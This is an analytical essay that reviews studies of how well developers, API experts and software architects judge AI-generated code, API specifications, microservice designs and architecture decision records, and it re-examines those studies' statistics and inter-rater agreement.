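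In the wider literature, productivity results are also more favorable when they are based on developers' perceptions than on objective measures, such as task times or counts of pull requests. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and classified 167 productivity results from the 27 papers that studied productivity explicitly. Of the results based on perceptions, 71.1% were positive and 6.7% negative, compared with 54.5% and 14.3% of those based on objective measures. Most of the remaining results in both groups showed no effect.

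That gap is real but modest, and developers' optimism may not explain all of it. The two sets of results come largely from different studies of different things, and Wittig and colleagues call their statistical comparison exploratory because some papers contributed several results. They also found that many questionnaires give developers no clear way to report harm. A developer who disagrees that AI improves their productivity may mean that it makes no difference or that it makes things worse. In its exit survey, however, METR asked 16 developers whether AI had decreased or increased the time and explained how to answer in either case, so they could easily have reported a slowdown.

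Few studies have collected both developers' estimates of their own speed and measurements of it. In its May 2026 report on the survey, METR said it knew of only one, its own first trial. The best evidence that developers misjudge their speed therefore comes from 16 people using tools that have since been replaced. The surveys and the review are consistent with that finding but could not have established it.

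### From errors about speed to errors about design

Developers who misjudge how long their work takes may be even worse at judging designs. A developer knows by the end of the day how long a task took, but the problems with a design may take a year to show. People learn to judge well when they soon find out how they did. If many hours of timed work did not correct the developers' estimates of their own speed, slower and vaguer feedback seems unlikely to correct their judgment of designs.

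The developers had less feedback about speed than this argument implies. They knew from the clock how long each task took, and were accurate about that, but they could not know how long the same task would have taken without AI. Judgements about design can lack the same kind of comparison, because nobody builds the rejected design either. The speed evidence is most relevant to design judgements that depend on this missing comparison, such as a developer's claim that the agent's architecture will save work.

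Many judgements about design do not depend on developers' estimates of their own speed. Anyone who opens the code of the four-part online shop can see the repeated tax calculation, and other programmers can check Doernenburg's objection to the empty string. Noticing such problems is more like logging the time spent on a task than guessing how much time AI has saved. It still takes careful reading. In the exit survey, 75% of the trial's developers said they read every line of AI-generated code they used, though this, like their speed estimates, is a self-report.

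A developer who enjoys working with an agent could also overrate both its speed and its designs. In *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Looi (2026) surveyed 147 professional developers in October and November 2025 and found that those who reported larger time savings also tended to report better code. The correlation was weak for coding (0.19) and stronger for testing (0.36). Looi takes this to mean that developers see no trade-off between speed and quality, but warns that asking the same people about both in one questionnaire can inflate the correlation. If a general liking for AI were the main reason for both answers, the correlation for coding would probably be well above 0.19.

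Other surveys show that developers judge speed and quality separately. Early in 2026, the research firm SlashData asked users of AI development tools how their work had changed. ITmedia's Japanese news article *「AIが得意なのはベテラン開発者の時短だった」 若手が採られない時代に積み上がる「人材負債」* reports that 70% said the quality and consistency of their code had improved. Only 49% said they spent less time on repetitive work, and 38% said they spent more, so at least 8% must have reported both better code and more time on repetitive work. Wittig and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Results about productivity were mostly positive, but five of the eight results about the AI tools themselves were negative, mainly because developers complained of inaccurate output.

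The developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. Although they overestimated their speed with AI, they were clearly not optimistic about everything it wrote.

These figures cannot rule out a bias that all developers share. A correlation shows whether the people who give high marks on one question also give high marks on the other. If every developer in Looi's survey had rated the code one point too high, the correlation would be the same. The mistake in METR's trial was a similar shift in the average, and researchers could detect it only because they had also measured how long the tasks took. Surveys of perceived code quality have no such measurement to check the ratings against.

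The trial offers some evidence on the quality of the finished work. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it was not, a difference that could easily be chance. Becker and colleagues also looked at the pull requests and saw no drop in quality. Misjudging their speed apparently did not lead these developers to submit noticeably worse code. However, the tasks were small, and reviewers may ask for changes for many reasons unrelated to design. Rush told Davison that the study "only speaks to time savings". METR has since asked maintainers (developers who can accept or refuse changes to a project) to review AI-written patches, which tests judgements of code more directly.

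The speed evidence justifies distrust of one kind of claim, that an AI-designed system is easier to change than the one the team would have built itself. This claim compares the system with one that does not exist. METR's developers were about 39 percentage points out on a similar comparison, even with time logs to help them. The team may be right, but its confidence is little evidence that it is. The trial gives no reason to doubt a reviewer who says that an agent has duplicated a function and can show where. Its measure of error in speed estimates also cannot be used to correct ratings of design. The trial does not show that such ratings are too favourable, because a developer could overestimate an agent's speed and underestimate its architecture.

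Developers in both trials had some sense of which tasks suited AI, even when they were wrong about its overall effect. Reviewers might similarly be better at choosing between two generated designs than at deciding whether either is good enough, but there is little reason to count on this. The two experts who ranked the four Norwegian systems did poorly at predicting which would be cheapest to maintain. A pull request also usually contains only one design, so the reviewer has to judge it without an alternative for comparison.

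## API designers who rated an AI's design above two human ones

In a 2026 study by Ahmad and colleagues at Google and MIT, sixteen experts scored three designs for the same system, one by an AI and two by engineers, without knowing which was which. They scored the AI's design highest, but the researchers worried that its polish might hide faults.

The designs were for an API, or application programming interface, which is the set of operations one program offers to others. The online shop might offer an operation called "get price", which takes a product number and returns an amount. A price-comparison site can then use it without knowing how the shop stores its prices. Once other programs depend on an API, mistakes in it are hard to correct. *API Design Reviews at Scale* (Macvean, Maly and Daughtry, 2016) gives the example of a misspelt "submit". A company can correct the spelling on a button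 without harm, but if it corrects the name in an API, every program that uses the misspelt name will fail until its developers update it, unless the company keeps the old version running.

Companies with many APIs also want them to resemble one another. Otherwise, one API might identify a region by a web address, another by a short name and a third by a code. Google's rules for avoiding this are called API Improvement Proposals, or AIPs.

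### Three specifications for a children's social network

Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the complete AIPs. Their system took a list of requirements, worked out the operations, applied Google's rules and wrote a specification with documentation. The task was to design the API of a social media platform for children, which needs both routine operations and more sensitive ones, such as linking children to parents and moderating content. Professional engineers had written the two human specifications in earlier research, each under different conditions.

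Half of the 16 experts had designed APIs for 11 to 15 years. Seven of the 16 were experts in the AIPs, two knew them very well, and three did not know them at all. Each expert scored all three specifications from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on 11 dimensions and wrote at least 25 words to justify each score. One dimension was whether the design met the requirements. The other ten come from *Describing and Measuring API Usability with the Cognitive Dimensions*, in which Clarke adapted an older framework so that teams at Microsoft could describe the trouble developers had with an API. The descriptions below follow *Measuring API Usability*, from Dr. Dobb's, and the rows are ordered from the AI's largest lead over the average human score to its smallest.

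| Dimension | Human A | AI | Human C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements fulfilment: does it do what was asked? | 2.00 | 3.19 | 2.31 |
| Penetrability: how easy is it to explore and understand? | 3.06 | 3.75 | 2.69 |
| Role expressiveness: is each part's place in the whole clear? | 2.81 | 3.44 | 2.50 |
| API elaboration: how far must developers adapt it? | 2.69 | 3.25 | 2.69 |
| Domain correspondence: do its parts match the subject? | 2.81 | 3.38 | 2.88 |
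| Premature commitment: how many decisions does it force on developers? | 2.88 | 3.25 | 2.63 |
| Consistency: can developers guess the rest from one part? | 3.06 | 3.50 | 3.13 |
| Working framework: how much must they keep in mind? | 3.19 | 3.50 | 3.13 |
| Abstraction level: are the operations too detailed or too general? | 3.00 | 3.38 | 3.13 |
| Progressive evaluation: can they try out half-finished code? | 3.25 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
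| Work-step unit: how much of a task fits into one step? | 3.06 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Averaged over all 11 dimensions, the AI's design scored 3.38, not far above the middle of the scale, and the human designs scored 2.89 and 2.84. The AI's biggest lead was on requirements, where the experts thought both human designs were poor.

Ahmad and colleagues write that the AI did significantly better on 10 of the 11 dimensions. But they report only one significance test for each human design, and both appear to compare overall scores. Some of the smaller leads on individual dimensions could easily be due to chance.

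### One request or three

Ahmad and colleagues illustrate the difference between the designs with the way a family signs up. In simplified form, the two extracts they print work like this:

| | AI's design | Human design |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Create a family account; add a child's profile | Create a parent's account; create a child's account; verify an email address |
| What the app sends | The parent's profile, all the children's profiles and the family's settings, together | The parent's name, email address and password, then a separate request for each child |
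| Requests for a parent with two children | 1 | 3, plus the email check |

The AI's single request either succeeds or fails as a whole. With the human design's three requests, the connection might drop after the first child, and the app would have to find out which accounts exist. But if the platform's owner later required parents to confirm their email address before a child could have an account, the human design could fit that check between the parent's request and the first child's. The AI's operation creates all the accounts at once, so the developers would have to split it or find a way to keep the children's profiles inactive, and the apps that use it might have to change too. As with Parnas's index program, the better design depends on which change is needed. Neither extract allows for a child with two parents, which many families would want.

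Ahmad and colleagues say this difference in structure directly explains why the AI scored higher for consistency. That is doubtful, because combining several requests into one does little to help a developer guess how the rest of the API works. Combining requests more directly affects how much of a task fits into one step, and on that dimension the AI only tied with one human design and led the other by 0.13.

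The AI's extract also breaks rules that Ahmad and colleagues had trained it on. Google's *Standard methods* says that the name of a create request must be the operation's name followed by "Request", but the AI called its operation CreateFamilyAccount and the request CreateFamilyRequest. Google's *Create methods* describes an automatic check for this mistake. The AI also used the field name "parent" for the mother or father, which Google's *Resource names* reserves for the place where a new item belongs in the API's hierarchy.

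The human extract also breaks the first of these rules, and Ahmad and colleagues may have shortened both extracts for print. Still, they describe the AI's specifications as adhering perfectly to the AIPs. One senior architect, after learning which design was the AI's, praised how seamlessly it had incorporated the AIPs. If the AI's extract is accurate, its design followed the AIPs less closely than it appeared to.

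### What the experts objected to

Some experts had more serious objections than those about naming. One with 11 years in financial technology found it very strange that the AI had put all user interactions into a single operation, since different interactions have different server and scaling requirements. A platform architect with 14 years' experience made a similar point about likes and comments, which the AI had treated as the same simple kind of record.

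Likes and comments put different demands on the system, though they look alike on the screen. If a post gets thousands of likes a minute, several servers can keep separate counts and add them up later, because nobody minds if the total is a few seconds out of date. A comment must still be there when its author reloads the page, and a reply must appear after the comment it answers. The AI joined likes and comments, which engineers will probably want to change separately. This is the opposite of the mistake in the four-part online shop, which scattered one calculation over several places.

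The AI's design also gave parents no way to block categories of content or to restrict which accounts their children could follow. The requirements did not list these controls, but Ahmad and colleagues consider them implicit in the mention of parental monitoring. An experienced designer of a children's platform would at least have asked whether to include them, even though monitoring children is arguably different from restricting them.

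Despite this gap, the AI had its largest lead on meeting the requirements. Its score of 3.19 is middling, so the experts didn't think the design was complete, but they thought the human designs were worse. Ahmad and colleagues do not report whether the human designs had the missing controls, what else the experts disliked about them, or how many of the 16 experts raised each objection to the AI's design. Readers therefore can't compare how many serious faults the experts found in each design.

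### The "illusion of correctness"

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a polished AI design creates an "illusion of correctness". Reviewers have traditionally treated small mistakes as a warning of larger ones. A designer in a hurry might misname a field and also forget to ask what parents need to control, so the bad name gives a reviewer reason to check the rest more closely. An AI's design can have good names even if it leaves out controls that parents need, so the reviewer gets no such warning. According to Ahmad and colleagues, this made it difficult for the experts to criticise the logic of the AI's design.

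The argument is plausible, but the study does not test it. Its main support is that 13 of the 16 experts thought a human had written the AI's design, but an expert who is wrong about the author can still notice that likes and comments should be separate. The experts Ahmad and colleagues quote did find the deeper faults. To show that polish hides faults, researchers would have to give some reviewers a tidy specification and others an untidy one with the same structural faults, and count how many in each group found them.

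Lack of time could also explain why experts missed things. The survey took about half an hour, in which each expert had to read three specifications, give 33 scores and write at least 825 words to justify them. That leaves about ten minutes per specification, including the writing. The written justifications may have reduced engagement by using up reading time, although Ahmad and colleagues say they ensured deep engagement. Experts in such a hurry would probably also miss structural faults in an untidy design.

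Ahmad and colleagues recommend that human designers become "curators", who refine the AI's drafts and decide when to depart from the rules. One of their experts, an enterprise architect, liked the idea because it would free people from checking consistency by hand. Curators would still have to judge the drafts, though, and AI has made that harder if the illusion of correctness is real.

### Whether the experts could recognise the AI's work

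After scoring the designs, the experts guessed which of the three was the AI's. Only three of the 16 (19%) were right, which Ahmad and colleagues call significantly below chance (χ² = 6.75, p = 0.009).

This appears to be a mistake. With three specifications to choose from, a guesser has a one-in-three chance of being right, so 16 guessers would get 5.3 right on average. The exact probability that three or fewer of them would be right is

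$$P(X \le 3) = \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{16}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{k}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{16-k} \approx 0.17$$

About one in six panels guessing at random would do this badly or worse. A chi-square test against a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly gives 1.53 (p = 0.22). Against a one-in-two chance, it gives 6.25, which is much closer to the published figure, so Ahmad and colleagues may have assumed a one-in-two chance.

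A result truly below chance would mean that the experts could tell the designs apart but drew the wrong conclusion. The data are compatible with both guessing and a modest ability to recognise AI work, since the 95% confidence interval for the experts' success rate runs from about 4% to 46%.

The experts' reasons suggest that they had no reliable way to tell which design was the AI's. Several who thought a human had written it pointed to its systematic consistency, and one said it felt like the work of somebody determined not to repeat old mistakes. The three who were right noticed much the same quality but found it suspicious, calling the design "too elegant" or "algorithmically perfect". Ahmad and colleagues named their paper after this reaction, although the design scored only 3.38 out of 5 on average. The experts had also just scored the designs, and some may have assumed that a human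 wrote the best one.

Since so few experts recognised the AI's design, a general liking for AI is unlikely to explain its high scores. Wrong guesses could still have affected the scores, because an expert who distrusted AI might have marked down a human design they suspected was the AI's.

### How far the experts agreed

Ahmad and colleagues describe the agreement between the experts as strong and report an ICC of 0.83. If that figure describes the average of all the raters, as is conventional for the type of ICC they report, ICC(2,k), it corresponds to only about 0.23 for a single expert. Converting the ends of its confidence interval (0.77 to 0.89) the same way gives a range of 0.17 to 0.34.

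Reviewers at Google have contradicted one another in real work as well. Macvean and colleagues surveyed teams whose APIs had been through the company's design reviews. Most were satisfied, and 35 of the 39 who answered thought the review had improved their API. But teams regularly complained of inconsistent advice. One team received contradictory messages about names. While another was developing its API, the recommended format for one kind of data changed from text to raw bytes and back.

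The 16 experts seem to have agreed much better about which design was best overall. Ahmad and colleagues compared the AI's design with each human one using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between each expert's scores for the two designs, ranks the 16 differences by size and adds up the ranks on each side. The ranks from 1 to 16 add up to 136, so if the experts had no shared preference, each side would get about 68, with a standard deviation of 19.34. If all 16 prefer the same design, the other side gets 0, and

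$$Z = \frac{0 - 68}{19.34} = -3.516$$

The published result for the AI against Human A is −3.517, and a tie between two of the differences would explain the last digit. Ahmad and colleagues do not say exactly what they entered into the test, but the match strongly suggests that all 16 experts gave the AI's design a higher overall score than Human A's. The result against Human C was −3.062, so a few experts may have disagreed there.

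This is compatible with an ICC of 0.23 for one expert. An overall score combines 11 scores, so an expert's more erratic judgements partly cancel out. The ICC also seems to treat every score on every dimension as a separate item. If the three specifications were the only items, the confidence interval would be far wider, from roughly 0.3 to almost 1. One expert's score on a single dimension, such as role expressiveness, is therefore not very reliable, but an expert who compares whole designs on many questions may be fairly reliable.

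However, the agreement applies only to these three designs. A low p-value means that another panel of similar experts would probably also prefer this AI design to these human ones. The study included only one design from the AI, so its results can't predict how experts would judge the next one, and the two human designs are hardly a fair sample of what engineers can do.

### A better design or a more familiar one

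The experts may have rewarded the AI for following Google's rules. Ahmad and colleagues trained it on the AIPs and also took the AIPs as their working definition of good design, and nine of the 16 experts knew them well. They themselves suspect that the AI's strongest advantages, which they list as consistency, penetrability and requirements fulfilment, owe more to the rules than to sound architecture. (They compare the leads by a measure that takes into account how widely the scores vary. In plain points, consistency comes only seventh of the 11.)

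Following design rules can also make an API better. In *Do RESTful API Design Rules Have an Impact on the Understandability*, Bogner, Kotstein and Pfaff (2023) tested 12 common rules for web APIs on 105 people, 59 of whom worked in industry. Each person saw six short examples that followed a rule and six that broke one, and answered a question about each example. For 11 of the 12 rules, people understood the examples that followed the rule significantly better. One rule is that a request to fetch data should use the command GET. Everyone understood the example that followed this rule, but only 60% understood the one that broke it.

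The exception was a rule that called for a long address, which placed a new server within an environment and the environment within a customer's account. Of those who saw the long address, 83% correctly understood what the request did, compared with 96% of those who saw a plain "/servers". The long address carried more information but seems to have made the request's purpose harder to see.

Bogner and colleagues also asked people how hard each example was to understand, and for nine of the 12 rules they rated the example that broke the rule as significantly harder. Opinions about whether an API is easy to understand therefore have some validity. But each example was a single request, and the rules came from textbooks, not from Google. An API can follow every such rule and still handle likes and comments in the same operation.

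Familiarity with the AIPs probably does not explain all of the AI's lead. If all 16 experts preferred its design to Human A's, then so did the three who did not know the AIPs. The AI's lead was also largest on requirements, and following naming rules does not add missing features. The most likely explanation is that the AI's specification was more complete and easier to read than the two human ones. Its documentation may have contributed, though Ahmad and colleagues do not state how well the engineers had documented theirs. They also do not report how the scores of experts who knew the AIPs compared with those of experts who did not, which would have tested the effect of familiarity more directly.

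The study covers one scenario and one set of company rules, and GPT-4o is far behind current models. A newer model might have included the parental controls. It might also have produced an even more polished document, so the study is a poor guide to how often reviewers would miss serious faults today.

No developer used any of the three designs. Clarke's team applied the dimensions mainly to what they saw when developers tried to write programs with an API. In an early study of Microsoft's .NET, participants could not finish a task in two hours. They found the right parts in the documentation but kept searching. Clarke's team traced the problem to the API's design, whose parts were too detailed to match how participants thought about the task, while the team that had built the API concluded that the documentation needed work. Microsoft added simpler parts, and six months later a new group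 did the same task in 20 minutes.

Experts who read a specification may not predict that sort of trouble. Farooq and Zirkler (2010) found that group reviews of APIs revealed some problems that usability tests did not. Macvean and colleagues report that, in data from Farooq's team, laboratory tests were 16 times as productive as reviews, although reviews were much faster and easier to staff.

Ahmad and colleagues also left out two of Clarke's 12 dimensions, learning style (what developers have to learn before they can use the API) and viscosity (how much effort it takes to make a change). The scores therefore do not include even the experts' opinions on which of the three designs would be easiest to change.

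## Architects who compared generated architectures with human ones

In another 2026 study, software architects again judged designs without knowing which came from an AI. They scored whole systems on modularity, which affects how easily developers can change a system. The same AI model produced the designs they liked best and the ones they found least plausible, but the researchers had added a single worked example to the prompt for the better designs.

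### How microservices divide a program

Microservices are small, separate programs that together do the work of one large program. Each service handles one part of the business, and developers can update or restart it without touching the others. The services send each other requests over a network. In an online shop, for example, the checkout could request a total from a pricing service, and a developer could change the tax rules in that service while the product pages kept running.

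The architect of such a system decides which services it has and which others each one calls. With too few services, the shop is one large program again, and with too many, a single sale takes a long string of requests. Each link also makes one service depend on another. If the checkout has to wait for a response from the pricing service, it stops working when the pricing service does. If two services call each other, developers can seldom change either one alone.

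### Three designs for each of two systems

*From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (Albuquerque, Renan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 model on two small systems in May and June 2025. Bookstore sells books, and PetClinic tracks pets, their owners and vet visits. The model received at least ten written requirements for each system and had to name the services, describe what each one did and list which services called which.

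The researchers ran the model twice for each system. The first prompt contained only instructions and requirements, and the second also contained a design they had prepared by hand for a different system. The resulting designs are called "unguided" and "guided" below.

Each system also had a human-made reference design, which serves as a point of comparison and not as the one right answer. Both systems are open-source, and a software tool had identified their services and links from the code and configuration files. Albuquerque and colleagues redrew all the designs in the same notation, so architects could not favor a design because its document was tidier, as they might have in the API study.

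The architects had at least five years' experience of designing distributed systems, which run on several computers at once. They received the requirements and the three designs for each system, labelled A, B and C in random order. They scored each design from 1 to 5 on four questions:

- **Correctness:** do the services and links follow from the requirements?
- **Completeness:** does the design cover everything the requirements imply?
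- **Modularity:** does each service have a clear job of its own, without needless links?
- **Plausibility:** could a team realistically build and run it?

### Counting the services and links

Before the architects gave their scores, the researchers counted how far each generated design matched the reference design. They used three standard measures. Precision is the share of the generated items that are also in the reference design. Recall is the share of the reference design's items that the model found. F1 combines the two:

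$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The two reference designs have 38 links between them. The unguided designs contained 32 of these, missed 6 and added 34 others, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{32}{32+34} = 0.48 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{32}{32+6} = 0.84$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.48 \times 0.84}{0.48 + 0.84} = 0.61$$

The ordinary average of 0.48 and 0.84 is 0.66. F1 is lower because it gives more weight to the smaller number, so a design cannot score well merely by including everything.

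| | Services found | Extra services | Links found | Extra links | F1 for links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookstore, unguided | 5 of 7 | 1 | 10 of 12 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Bookstore, guided | 7 of 7 | 0 | 12 of 12 | 4 | 0.86 |
| PetClinic, unguided | 6 of 7 | 2 | 22 of 26 | 26 | 0.59 |
| PetClinic, guided | 7 of 7 | 1 | 24 of 26 | 10 | 0.80 |

o3 was better at naming services than at linking them. For services, F1 was 0.79 without a worked example and 0.97 with one. But both systems are public, so o3 may have seen them in training. Each design also came from a single run. As Albuquerque and colleagues acknowledge, o3 may also have inferred from the worked example how many services and links to use.

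F1 is a poor guide to the quality of the links in PetClinic. Seven services can have 7 × 6 = 42 one-way links, and the reference design has 26 of them. A design that linked every service to every other would include all 26 and add 16, for an F1 of 0.76. No architect would recommend that design, yet its score is close to the guided design's 0.80. An "extra" link or service may also be a good idea that the original developers did not have.

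### What the architects preferred

An earlier paper by Pereira, Albuquerque and colleagues on the same study, *Toward Generating Microservice Architectures from Textual Requirements with Large Language Models*, also gives the scores for the reference designs. The first column below is calculated from the counts of services and links.

| | Share of possible links | Correctness | Completeness | Modularity | Plausibility |
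|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookstore, reference | 29% | 3.70 | 3.35 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Bookstore, unguided | 60% | 3.50 | 4.25 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Bookstore, guided | 38% | 4.75 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| PetClinic, reference | 62% | 3.25 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| PetClinic, unguided | 86% | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| PetClinic, guided | 61% | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 |

The guided designs scored at least as high as the reference designs on every question. The unguided ones scored well on completeness but only 2.00 on plausibility.

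It is unclear how many architects gave these scores. Albuquerque and colleagues say there were six, but six people giving whole-number scores cannot average 4.75, because their scores would have to add up to 28.5. Four people can, with a total of 19. Pereira and colleagues mention six experts in their description of the method and four in their summary and results. Perhaps the researchers recruited six and only four rated each design. (The 3.35 fits neither number and may be a misprint.)

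Neither paper reports how far the architects agreed, but the average scores limit how much they can have disagreed. If there were four architects, at least three must have found the guided design more plausible than the unguided one, for both systems. Their plausibility scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, add up to 18 for each guided design and 8 for each unguided design. If two architects had not preferred the guided design, they would have given it at least 8 points between them, because the other two could give at most 10. They would then have given the unguided design at least 8 points as well, leaving none for the other two, who had to give at least 1 each. By the same reasoning, at least three preferred the guided PetClinic design to the reference design, but for Bookstore it might have been only two.

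### Faults that show in a diagram

The architects' comments explain the low scores for the unguided designs. One wrote of PetClinic that "All the services seem to be calling each other", which is nearly true, since the design had 48 of the 56 possible links. Others objected that its services sent requests to the gateway, which is supposed to receive requests from outside and pass them on. Both faults are easy to see in a diagram, where they appear as a tangle of lines and arrows pointing the wrong way.

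But the architects' scores did not depend only on the number of links. Both guided designs had more links than the reference designs and still scored higher on plausibility. Even on modularity, the question most directly about needless links, the tangled unguided PetClinic design scored 3.00, the same as the reference design.

A missing service is harder to notice than an extra line because nothing on the page shows that it is missing. The unguided Bookstore design lacked two of the reference design's seven services, including authentication, which handles logging in. It still scored 4.25 for completeness, compared with 3.35 for the reference design, and one architect praised its complete coverage of the requirements. Some architects noticed that authentication was missing. But one complained that the guided design included an authentication service without an explicit requirement for it,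 although Pereira and colleagues say the requirements mentioned it once.

A change that the architects considered an improvement could also lower a design's score. The reference design for PetClinic has no separate service for pets, and more than one architect thought it should. In their comments, architects praised the guided design for separating clients, pets, visits and vets. The one extra service that lowers the guided design's precision may well be the pet service they wanted.

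### What the ratings cannot show about operation

Nobody built or ran any of the generated designs. The architects predicted that the unguided ones would be hard to maintain and to scale to more users. Those predictions are reasonable, but a diagram omits much of what determines whether they are correct. A line between two services looks the same whether they exchange one request a day or a thousand a second. The diagram also does not show what the checkout does when the pricing service does not respond, or how two services keep their records consistent if a connection drops halfway through an order.

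PetClinic's reference design gives the clearest reason to be wary of the architects' plausibility ratings. It describes an existing program, so a team can build it, yet the architects gave it 2.25 for plausibility, barely more than they gave the design in which almost every component called every other.

The architects may have had good reasons for the low rating. They commented on duplicated configuration services and a heavy reliance on one administration service, and a program can run despite a clumsy design. The diagram may also have made the program look worse than it is, because the tool that produced it can miss links set up outside the code. But the score shows that a design rated low for plausibility can still work.

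The comparison also favoured the AI because its designs directly answered the list of requirements that the architects had in front of them. The original developers had not worked from that list, which the researchers edited later, and they were not there to explain their omissions. It is therefore fair to conclude that experienced architects can prefer a generated design to a human one on paper, but the study did not test whether the preferred design would have been cheaper to run or change.

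### One senior architect and two junior ones

Architects also judge designs from written explanations. *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (Dhar, Kakran and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of getting a language model to write architecture decision records, using 4,344 real records from GitHub. In one task, the model wrote the decision from a description of the problem, and in the other it wrote the rest of the record from only a title.

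With plain prompting, the model received only the task. With retrieval, the prompt also included two similar records. With fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model further on real records. Their own method, DRAFT, combines retrieval with fine-tuning.

Two of the researchers rated the results for 64 records, and outside raters then judged 14 of the same records. A senior architect with more than ten years in industry rated all 14. Two doctoral students with two years in industry rated seven each, and Dhar and colleagues treat them as a single junior rater. For each record, the raters saw the four generated texts in random order, without knowing which method had produced which. They gave each text up to five stars for architectural correctness and up to five for closeness to the human text, which they could see. They were therefore comparing AI texts with one another, not guessing who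 had written them.

The senior and junior raters reached quite different conclusions. These are their average correctness scores for decisions the model wrote from a problem. The junior figures are calculated from the senior and combined averages.

| | Senior architect | Junior raters |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 4.21 | 3.43 |
| DRAFT | 2.36 | 3.29 |

The senior architect rated retrieval almost two stars higher. For the junior raters, the difference was 0.14 stars, or two stars in total over 14 decisions. On the task of writing a whole record from its title, the senior architect gave retrieval 4.14 for correctness and no other method more than 2.14. The junior raters' averages for the four methods were within 0.6 of each other on every question.

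One senior architect is too few to show how experience affects judgement. The architect may have seen faults the students missed, or may have just preferred fuller explanations. The "junior" averages also combine ratings from two students who never rated the same record, so they could hide a disagreement between them.

The two researchers, in contrast, gave DRAFT the highest average on both tasks and both questions. For decisions, its average correctness score was 3.68, compared with 3.55 for retrieval. They too rated the texts without labels, but they may have recognised the style of the system they had built. They also rated 50 records that the outside raters did not see, which could explain part of the difference between the two groups' ratings.

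### Short answers and long ones

The length of the answers, or something associated with it, seems to have affected the scores. The human decisions were short, with a median of 73 tokens, or about 58 words. DRAFT had learned to be similarly brief, and the outside raters' most frequent complaint was that its answers were too concise. They also said that the reasons were missing and described one answer as "a blanket statement". They found the retrieval answers more elaborate, though these sometimes contained invented details.

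Longer answers did not necessarily score higher. Plain prompting could produce decisions up to nine times as long as the human ones, but the outside raters scored it below retrieval. One of the researchers complained of an "insanely long decision for a simple ADR entry". Some of the answers from plain prompting also stopped partway through, so length alone cannot explain the low scores.

The study also cannot separate the effect of length from that of reasoning. A decision explained with reasons is more useful to a later developer, so the senior architect may have been right to prefer it. But a model can also write a convincing reason for a poor decision. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give raters the same decision with a sound explanation, with an equally long but empty one, and with none.

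The raters did not score the human records for correctness. If they had scored them blind alongside the generated ones, they might have complained that the human records also left out the reasons. DRAFT came closest to the human records on the study's main automatic measure of similarity, which may be partly why the senior architect disliked it.

### Three annotators and 200 generated programs

The largest of these samples comes from *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). In this benchmark, coding agents receive a vague request for a program, can question a simulated customer, and must then build the whole program. It contains 480 tasks, and the agents' results came from six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

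An AI critic reads the finished code without running it and scores the quality of the design, including, for example, whether the code is organised sensibly for its size and keeps different concerns apart. To check the critic, Peng and colleagues had three graduate annotators score 200 of the generated programs from 0 to 100 using the same definitions. The researchers do not describe the annotators' professional experience, so the annotators' scores are weaker evidence about senior developers than about how hard the task is.

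The paper reports two versions of the intraclass correlation, both for a single rater. Suppose one annotator scores three programs 40, 50 and 60, and another scores them 60, 70 and 80. Their *consistency* is 1 because they agree on which programs are better and by how much, but their *absolute agreement* is much lower because the second annotator scores every program 20 points higher. For design quality, the annotators' consistency was 0.37 and their absolute agreement was 0.22.

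These two figures are enough to divide up the variation in the scores:

- About 22% came from real differences between the programs, as far as the annotators agreed on them.
- About 40% came from some annotators being stricter than others.
- The remaining 38% came from disagreements about particular programs and from chance.

An annotator's general strictness therefore affected the score more than the program did. When they scored how closely a program's behaviour matched the original's, however, consistency and absolute agreement were both 0.24, so the three annotators were about equally strict. Their standards seem to have differed specifically on what counts as a good design.

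Averaging the three annotators' scores raises absolute agreement to about 0.46 by the Spearman-Brown formula. The critic's scores correlated with that average at 0.47 and were off by about 18 points out of 100. The annotators' inconsistency explains some of the mismatch, since even a critic that judged design perfectly would be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.80.

### Why raters agreed in some studies and not in others

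The architects who compared microservice designs must have agreed quite well about plausibility, while the graduate annotators agreed poorly about design quality. Several differences between the studies probably contributed to this gap, but the explanation is partly guesswork because no study varied one condition at a time.

Agreement among architects depends partly on how much the designs differ, and it is easy when one design links nearly everything to everything else. If Albuquerque and colleagues had left out the unguided designs, the architects would have had a harder choice, and for Bookstore as many as half of them may not have found the guided design more plausible than the reference design. High agreement in a study that includes an obviously bad design is weak evidence of how experts would judge two reasonable ones.

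The studies also gave raters different amounts to read. A diagram with seven or eight services fits on one page, so every architect could look at all of it. The original programs in ICAE-Bench average 258 files and more than 35,000 lines of code. Many of the agents' versions were smaller, but an annotator with 200 programs to score is still unlikely to have read each one closely. Two people who read different files may give different scores even if they have the same idea of good design. The decision records were the shortest of all, but the raters still disagreed about them, apparently because they had different ideas of what a good record should contain.

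Experience does not guarantee agreement. The API study's experts were far more experienced than most graduates, yet its published figure implies a reliability of about 0.23 for one expert, almost the same as the annotators' 0.22. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the experts scored three designs on many separate questions, while the annotators gave each of 200 programs one overall design score. Even so, senior developers would not necessarily have done much better than the annotators on the same task.

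The form of the question also affects the rankings. Each architect scored all three versions of the same system, so a strict architect marked all three down without changing their order. When annotators score unrelated programs from 0 to 100, differences in strictness can change the order, because one annotator may use 50 to mean "acceptable" and another may use it to mean "poor".

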